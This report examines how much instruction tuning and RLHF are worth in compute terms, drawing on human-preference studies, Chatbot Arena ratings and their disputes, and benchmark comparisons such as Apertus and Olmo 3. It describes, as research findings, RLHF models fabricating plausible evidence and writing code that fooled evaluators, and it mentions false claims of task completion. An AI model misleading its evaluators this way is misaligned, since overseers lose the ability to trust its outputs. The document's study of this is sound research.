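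The researchers began with supervised tuning and then applied RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they lacked enough human judgements, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitates human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

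They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students who could program, to judge whether outputs were correct. The evaluators had 3 minutes for a reading question and 10 for a program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
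|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF looks like a clear improvement over supervised tuning when measured by raters' approval, but it barely changed the models' correctness.

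After RLHF, the reading model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one case, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators could easily see what was wrong with it.

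The evaluators had only three minutes with a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With more time, they would presumably have been harder to mislead. The programming reward was also deliberately easy to satisfy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem was the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself. But people who rate chatbots for free on a website are unlikely to check more carefully than evaluators who earn a bonus for being right.

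### What raters judge well

These results come from tasks where the rater can't easily tell whether an answer is right. But most of what OpenAI's customers asked for was writing or brainstorming, and a person who requests a story about a bear and a seal can tell whether the answer is a story and includes both animals. The preference for InstructGPT is therefore better evidence of real improvement on such requests than on, say, medical questions.

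Hosking and colleagues measured which faults affect overall ratings. Crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and a separate group rated the outputs' quality. Six of the ten types lowered the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, while factual errors and misreadings of the request lowered them much less. The other four types appeared in under 1% of outputs, so the study provides little evidence of how much raters mind them.

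As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written to a different prompt. Raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Such mismatched answers resemble GPT-3's typical failure, which is to continue a request instead of answering it. People notice this failure immediately, and ratings that penalize it measure something useful.

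Benchmarks of the time often could not detect the same failure. On multiple-choice tests, Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 by comparing the probabilities it gave to the listed answers, so the model did not have to write an answer. A model could do well on such a test and still be useless to someone typing a question. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval now measure part of what raters rewarded.

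Making things up less often is also a real improvement. OpenAI's raters found that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a source text. Those texts had to fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, so they were less than half as long as the passages in Wen's reading task and easier to check. Gudibande's imitation models made similar gains, staying on task and producing less toxic text than base LLaMA, even though they knew no more.

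A compute multiplier estimated from human preferences is therefore most believable when it reflects whether the model answered the question, kept to the requested format and wrote well, because raters can judge these by reading the response. A win rate needs support from another test when raters would have to look up facts or follow reasoning that is too long for the time they have.

### From votes to ratings

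Most large-scale evidence about preferences now comes from public leaderboards, above all Chatbot Arena. It opened in 2023 under the research organization LMSYS, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote.

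The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that links a reward model to raters' choices, but with one number per model instead of one per answer. On the customary scale, borrowed from chess, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. Fitting all the ratings at once accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, and two models don't have to meet for the site to rank them.

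*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found good agreement between visitors and expert raters. This is some evidence that the votes are reliable, though experts can share visitors' preferences for length and confidence. The ratings also can't provide a CEG directly, because nearly all the models on the leaderboard are tuned and there is no curve of base models to compare them with.

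In August 2024 the operators introduced an adjustment for style, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds the differences in style between two answers to the formula, so that they can explain part of the result:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the total. For length, it is

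(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 520 tokens against 500 counts as a tiny difference (0.02), and 40 against 20 as a large one (0.33). The fit estimates γ for each feature along with the models' strengths. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. The adjustment changed several ranks considerably:

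| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, the smaller models of their families, tied with one of the largest open models. Afterwards, both were well behind it. Their developers have not published their sizes, so the tie can't be converted into a size ratio. It also depended partly on formatting, which makes it weaker evidence that tuning makes up for size.

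The adjustment can also remove too much. LMSYS pointed out that an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, in which case the formula treats some of its quality as an effect of length. None of the four features measures whether an answer is true or how confident it sounds. The operators later tried adjusting for emotional tone as well, because newer models had become more expressive.

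### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard. A different version, which Meta's announcement called "an experimental chat version", had earned that rating and reached second place. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements are quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

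heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not forbid customized models and that the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental". Meta said it was trying out many versions and had optimized this one for chat. LMArena changed its policies in response.

Two versions of Meta's Maverick model ended up ranked 30 places apart, apparently because Meta had tuned them differently. Someone who converted the higher rank into compute would have credited Maverick with a large advantage that the downloadable version did not have. Meta did not release the experimental version, so outsiders had little chance to check whether it was also more accurate or only more likeable.

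### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operators' reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's rules encouraged this. They objected mainly that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. They also examined 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

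Picking the highest of several versions' ratings raises the expected rating even if the versions are equally good, because each rating depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

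LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this:

- **Private testing.** Any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024. LMArena estimated that choosing among 50 versions, with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.
- **The simulation.** Singh and colleagues had simulated a much larger benefit, but LMArena objected that it depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.
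- **The identical copies.** Their margins of error, of around 20 points each, overlapped.

LMArena seems right that luck has little effect. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of the time, and new votes would correct a lead that came from luck. But when the versions really differ, choosing the one voters like best produces a lasting gain in votes. LMArena considers this a service because it helps developers find their best models. It helps users only if "best" means more than "most liked" and the developer releases the winning version.

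The two sides also disagreed over how much of the leaderboard's data goes to open models. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9%, and criticized the paper for a figure of 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%.

Their experiment with training data bears more directly on the value of tuning. They tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, for the same number of steps, and varied only the share of the data that came from Chatbot Arena. They then measured its win rate against a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and its accuracy on MMLU:

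| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a test of exam subjects, stayed level or fell slightly. Because the same three models took both tests, this is unusually clear evidence that the same tuning can be worth different amounts when measured by preferences and by benchmarks. LMArena replied that GPT-4o, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers. This does not explain why MMLU scores did not rise. It is a fair objection to using the win rate to predict a leaderboard rank, although ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with those based on visitors' votes.

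Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts submitted in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of one month's prompts can therefore prepare for the next month's, much as it could for a benchmark.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The operators have since adopted several safeguards, listed in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since September 2025, models that were tested anonymously have carried a "preliminary" label until they collect enough votes after release. The site also discards votes from people with abnormal voting patterns, limits repeated prompts and removes conversations in which users try to get a model to reveal its name. The style adjustment had evidently become standard by August 2025, when Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard. Arena now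 publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, and it open-sourced its ranking software in February 2026.

New biases still turn up. In March 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases. This makes the ratings a better measure of visitors' preferences, but the ratings still don't show whether a preferred answer was correct.

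Arena has also begun to use evidence other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, has to correct the model or tries again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims of having finished a task. A user might well vote for an answer containing such a claim, much as Wen's evaluators approved programs that didn't work.

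## How the gain changes with model size, and what recent models show

Researchers measured most of the multipliers above on only one or two models each, and many of those models are now four or five years old. Forecasters who use these multipliers have to assume they also hold for other model sizes and newer training methods. When researchers have applied the same tuning to models of several sizes, the gain has often changed with size and has sometimes become a loss.

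### The same tuning at different sizes

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues tuned base models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on the same mixture of about 40 tasks, then tested them on types of task left out of the mixture. Tuning clearly helped the two largest models but made the three smaller ones worse. The same recipe therefore had a CEG below 1 at 8 billion parameters and above 1 at 68 billion. They suggest that learning the 40 tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general.

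Instruction tuning doesn't always hurt small models, though. T0 gained from it at 3 billion parameters and Flan-T5 at 780 million, perhaps because T5's pretraining suits later tuning. The size at which tuning started to help FLAN, somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, is probably specific to its base model and data rather than a general property of instruction tuning.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons. Unlike OpenAI, they used no written demonstrations and mixed in no pretraining text. They averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. The small models lost a lot of accuracy. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters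 gained accuracy when tested zero-shot and stayed level when the prompt included solved examples. The CEG was therefore below 1 for small models, above 1 for large models without examples, and about 1 for large models with them.

Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They cited earlier findings that larger models learn more effectively from tuning and forget less of what they knew. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest interventions of this kind help more as models grow. But size alone does not prevent losses, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost 20 points on SQuADv2 after RLHF that did not mix in pretraining text. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's seven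 tests were mostly multiple-choice.

Larger models risk less harm from tuning, but they also have less to gain from it on familiar kinds of test. On MMLU, tuning was worth a factor of about 5.3 in compute for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and only 1.8 for the 62-billion-parameter version, because the larger base model could already answer many of the questions.

### More pretraining text

Developers can also spend extra compute on more text instead of a larger model. The usual formula for training compute treats the two alike. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that training on more text can make a model respond worse to tuning.

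In one study, researchers instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving through all 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version. The gap was up to 3% on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to instructions, and about 2% on standard benchmarks. The tuned 3-trillion-token version performed roughly as well as the tuned 1.5-trillion-token version.

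If the tuned versions at 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens score the same, a base model would need the same compute C′ to match either. But the second used twice as much pretraining compute C, so its CEG, C′ / C, is half as large, even though the tuning data and method are identical.

The alternative definition reduces the tuned model's compute until its score matches the base model's. This becomes ambiguous when the tuned score rises and then falls as compute increases, because the tuned model can then match the same base model at two different amounts of compute.

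Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights. They pretrained models with 30 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise damaged text prediction more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than this damage grew, but later the damage grew faster.

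They also derived the turning point for a much simpler network, with two linear layers of width d. Such a network learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning the n-th pattern, of strength σₙ, removes an error of σₙ². But noise with variance γ² in the weights now disturbs that pattern too, which adds an error of 2dγ²σₙ. The expected error of the noisy network therefore changes by at least

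(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

This is positive once σₙ falls below 2dγ². From then on, each additional pattern makes the noisy network worse, even though the undisturbed network keeps improving.

Developers can limit the damage from tuning by adjusting the weights in smaller steps, but the model may then learn less from the tuning data. When the researchers chose the best step size for each task, the decline disappeared on some tasks and remained on others.

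There is less evidence from full-sized models. The 7-billion-parameter models in the study showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. The study does not establish that this ratio determines when the decline begins. If it does, some current small models are far past that point. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines, trained on 36 trillion tokens, has seen about 21,000 tokens per parameter. Improving the pretraining text may be safer than adding more of it. In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) selected better pretraining text for models with 124 million and 720 million parameters and found that the gains survived instruction tuning.

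If larger models tolerate tuning better and longer-trained models tolerate it worse, two base models with equal compute can respond differently to the same tuning. A forecaster would then need to know both the total compute and how the developer divided it between model size and training text.

### Thousands of models at equal compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* ignores that division and compares base models with the 98th percentile of tuned models at equal total compute. Where possible, Zhang and colleagues also compared a base model with the best-performing tuned version of the same model, which comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning.

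| Test | Tuned models' 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gap between base and tuned |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 82.8% | wide |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 53.9% | wide |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | narrow |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | narrow |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | narrow |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | narrow |

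The pattern held across the whole range of compute. This is the best evidence that tuning helps with the same tests at different model sizes. The study reports the gaps in points, and converting them to compute would be hard because larger base models often score below smaller ones. The curve for the best tuned models rises much more consistently.

The size of the gain also depends on when the models were released. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, a curve fitted to earlier models also fit those from the next few months well, but on MATH Level 5, newer models kept exceeding it. The researchers estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Tuning doesn't explain all of this rise, since the newer base models also had better pretraining. But a claim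 that a small model matches a much larger one is now far more plausible for mathematics than for knowledge.

Recent progress has also varied with model size. Among models missing from the public leaderboard the study started with, many of them newer, the MATH curve rose mainly at high compute and hardly at all at low compute. Measuring the multiplier only on small models would have missed most of that improvement.

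The researchers used the 98th percentile instead of the best score because of outliers. One tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. Taken at face value, the outlier's BBH score would imply an enormous CEG from tuning. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but the model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", and it seems likely that it was trained specifically for the tests.

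### A worked example: Apertus

Apertus, a Swiss family of open models released in 2025, is a good candidate for a current estimate. It has base and tuned versions at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both sizes were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, so the larger base model took 70/8 = 8.75 times as much compute. *Apertus* (2025) notes that the developers had not yet applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which most of the models they compared it with had received. Its tuning is therefore closer than most to the instruction tuning and preference training of earlier years.

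| Test | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.6 | 60.9 | 65.2 | below 1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 48.2 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 8.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13.1 | 18.2 | 17.4 | above 8.75 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | no score | 71.7 | no score | unknown |

For GSM8K the interpolation is

(62.9 − 48.2) / (63.0 − 48.2) = 0.993

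CEG = 8.75^0.993 ≈ 8.6

So tuning was worth nearly a ninefold increase in compute on grade-school mathematics and nothing measurable on exam knowledge.

The scores were not all measured under the same conditions. All the tuned scores and the base MMLU scores come from the Apertus developers. The base GSM8K and MATH scores come from *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a competing open model family, whose developers used their own prompts and scoring. Even the two MMLU scores for the 8-billion-parameter model may not be comparable, because the Apertus developers scored base models by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers but scored tuned models mostly on written answers, with simplified prompts and extra filters to find the final answer.

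The Olmo developers measured the same 8-billion-parameter base model at 65.0 on MMLU, 3.4 points higher than the Apertus developers did. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added only 3.6 points. Changing the test software therefore affected the MMLU score almost as much as using 8.75 times the compute.

On BBH, whether tuning helped depends on who ran the test. In the Olmo developers' tests, the small base model scored 48.1 and the large one 58.8. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.9 in the Apertus developers' tests, for a CEG of 4.9, but 42.2 in the Olmo developers' tests, for a CEG below 1. On MATH, the Olmo developers measured 21.9 for the small tuned model, and it beats the large base model whichever developers' score is used.

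At 70 billion parameters, tuning raised Apertus's GSM8K score by 14.6 points, almost exactly as much as at 8 billion. It raised MATH by 13.4 points, compared with 5.1 for the 8B model, and MMLU by 4.4 points, whereas the 8B model lost 0.7. C′ can't be measured for the 70B model because there is no larger Apertus, but the CEG can still be calculated from the compute a tuned model would need to match the 70B base model. On MMLU, that is about a third of the base model's compute, which gives a CEG of about 3, compared with less than 1 for the 8B model.

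### An older pair tested alike

*OLMoE* (2024) avoids the mismatch in testing because it tested two older OLMo models, before and after supervised tuning, under the same conditions. The multipliers below use model size as a stand-in for compute.

| Test | 1B base → tuned | 7B base → tuned | CEG at 1B | CEG at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.0 → 36.0 | 50.8 → 54.2 | 2.3 | above 1 |
| GSM8K | 7.0 → 12.5 | 32.5 → 25.0 | 1.5 | below 1 |
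| BBH | 22.5 → 27.2 | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1.9 | below 1 |
| IFEval | 20.5 → 26.1 | 19.6 → 39.7 | undefined | undefined |

On GSM8K and BBH, tuning helped the small model and hurt the large one, the reverse of the FLAN result. The two models may have been tuned on different data, since the mixes varied between models, according to the paper. The table may also contain a mistake, because the averages printed for these two models do not match their individual scores.

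On IFEval, tuning raised OLMo's score by 5.6 points at 1 billion parameters and by 20.1 points at 7 billion. However, the larger base model did no better than the smaller one, so no compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can be calculated. The missing base scores for Apertus might not have yielded a CEG either, for the same reason.

### What current tuning contains

Olmo 3, the 2025 successor to these models, has much larger gains. It comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the larger base model took about 4.7 times as much compute to train. The tuned versions are Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which first writes out long reasoning. *Olmo 3* reports scores after each of three tuning stages. Supervised tuning comes first, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The last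 stage is reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Test and 7B version | Base | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | 32B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Think | 66.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| MATH, Instruct | 40.0 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 43.8 |
| MATH, Think | 40.0 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 43.8 |
| BBH, Instruct | 63.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
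| IFEval, Instruct | no score | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | no score |

The CEG is above 4.7 on MMLU and MATH, and about 2.3 on BBH. A straight line through the two base models' MATH scores would give the finished Instruct model a CEG of more than 100 million, because the base curve is again nearly flat. The test conditions also favour the tuned models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens before answering. The developers tested the base models with a separate suite and, on MMLU, in multiple-choice form.

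More importantly, these gains come partly from larger models, which generated much of the tuning data. The Think model's supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mainly by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models from other developers. A 7-billion-parameter model that imitates them benefits from their training compute, which C does not include. Qwen3 would not give a cleaner estimate, because its smaller models also learned from the largest model in their family, according to *Olmo 3*.

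The developers built even the Think model's preference data without human raters. They paired answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and treated the larger model's answer as the better one. Further supervised tuning on the better answers alone lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The improvement therefore came from the contrast between the answers rather than from imitating the better ones.

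The Olmo base model has also been trained on more than ordinary text. After the main pretraining, its developers added a 100-billion-token stage, called midtraining, that includes mathematics and code problems, questions with answers, instructions and written-out reasoning. This stage used less than 2% of the training tokens and raised the small model's MATH score from 12.2 to 41.4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.7 before its own midtraining. The small model's 29-point gain counts towards tuning if a forecaster takes the checkpoint before midtraining as the base model, and towards pretraining if they take the one after it.

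To measure how much the instruction and reasoning data contributed, the developers trained on an intermediate version of the mix without it. The average score on mathematics tests was 43.1 without this data and 48.7 with it, and scores on every other group of tests were also lower without it. Some existing instruction collections, including Flan, contained complete validation or test splits of benchmarks, which the developers removed. After the removal, scores fell on DROP and SQuAD but not on GSM8K.

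Including instruction data in a base model's training can also lower its benchmark score, which would exaggerate the measured gain from tuning. In one experiment, the developers included the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The base model then produced these markers in its answers, the scoring program had trouble finding the results, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems adds a further gain, which also varies with model size. In *Tulu 3* (2024), it raised MATH scores by 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.7 at 70 billion. It did not improve the larger model's GSM8K score, which was already 93.5%. Among Olmo's Instruct models, the larger one gained more. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 20.4% to 32.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model from 23.3% to 57.9%. A harder test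 leaves a large model more room to improve. The larger model also belongs to a later release, Olmo 3.1, so its training may have differed in other ways.

The GPU time spent on reinforcement learning is no longer negligible. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think, the developers continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which is about 11% of the GPU time they had spent on pretraining. By comparison, RLHF for the largest InstructGPT took 1.6% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. The share in FLOP is probably much lower than 11%, because the GPUs spend most of this stage generating text, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle.

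The extra 21 days raised the score on IFBench, an instruction-following test not used during development, from 47.6% to 68.1%. AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1% and MMLU from 85.4% to 86.4%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval, a measure of preference, fell from 74.2% to 69.1%. The extra days would therefore have raised a CEG based on the benchmarks and lowered one based on AlpacaEval.
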